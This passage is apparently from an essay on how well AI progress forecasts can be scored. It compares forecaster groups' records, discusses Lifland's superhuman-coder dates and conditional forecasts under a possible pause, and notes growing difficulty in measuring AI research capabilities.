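Other forecasters' records also suggest that the right allowance depends on who made the forecast. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had expected much slower progress than occurred, and AI experts had expected somewhat slower progress. AI company leaders were the main group that had been too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd found that it would have worked well to assume their six-month predictions would take six to 18 months. Adding the same allowance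 to a superforecaster's date would have further delayed a forecast that was already too late.

### What nobody can score yet

No superhuman coder has arrived yet, so nobody can tell whether Lifland's model date of December 2028 or the lengthened date of 2030 is more accurate. Current forecasts favour the model's date. A superhuman AI researcher must be able to automate coding, so if one arrives in 2027, a superhuman coder would probably arrive well before 2030. The correction to 2030, which Lifland judged "more right" in December 2025, would then have made the forecast worse. If progress stalls, the later date could look better again. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 not far below 50%, and worries that some people are overreacting to METR's report.

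A single outcome also can't test ranges this wide. Lifland's 80% range in April 2025 ran from 2026 to after 2050, so it would contain almost any plausible arrival date. Checking whether such ranges are too wide would require a set of similar forecasts and their outcomes.

The forecast is conditional on no deliberate slowdown, so it could not be scored if one happened. Lifland and colleagues now call for an industry-wide pause, which would break that condition. A reader might accept a 60% chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 without a slowdown, but think that a slowdown has a 25% chance of happening and would cut the 60% to 10%. For that reader, the overall chance is 47.5%.

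Even without a pause, the evidence may become harder to interpret. In December 2025, Kokotajlo worried that METR would have almost given up measuring time horizons by 2027, because longer tasks cost far more to build and to test on people. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are already becoming harder to measure.
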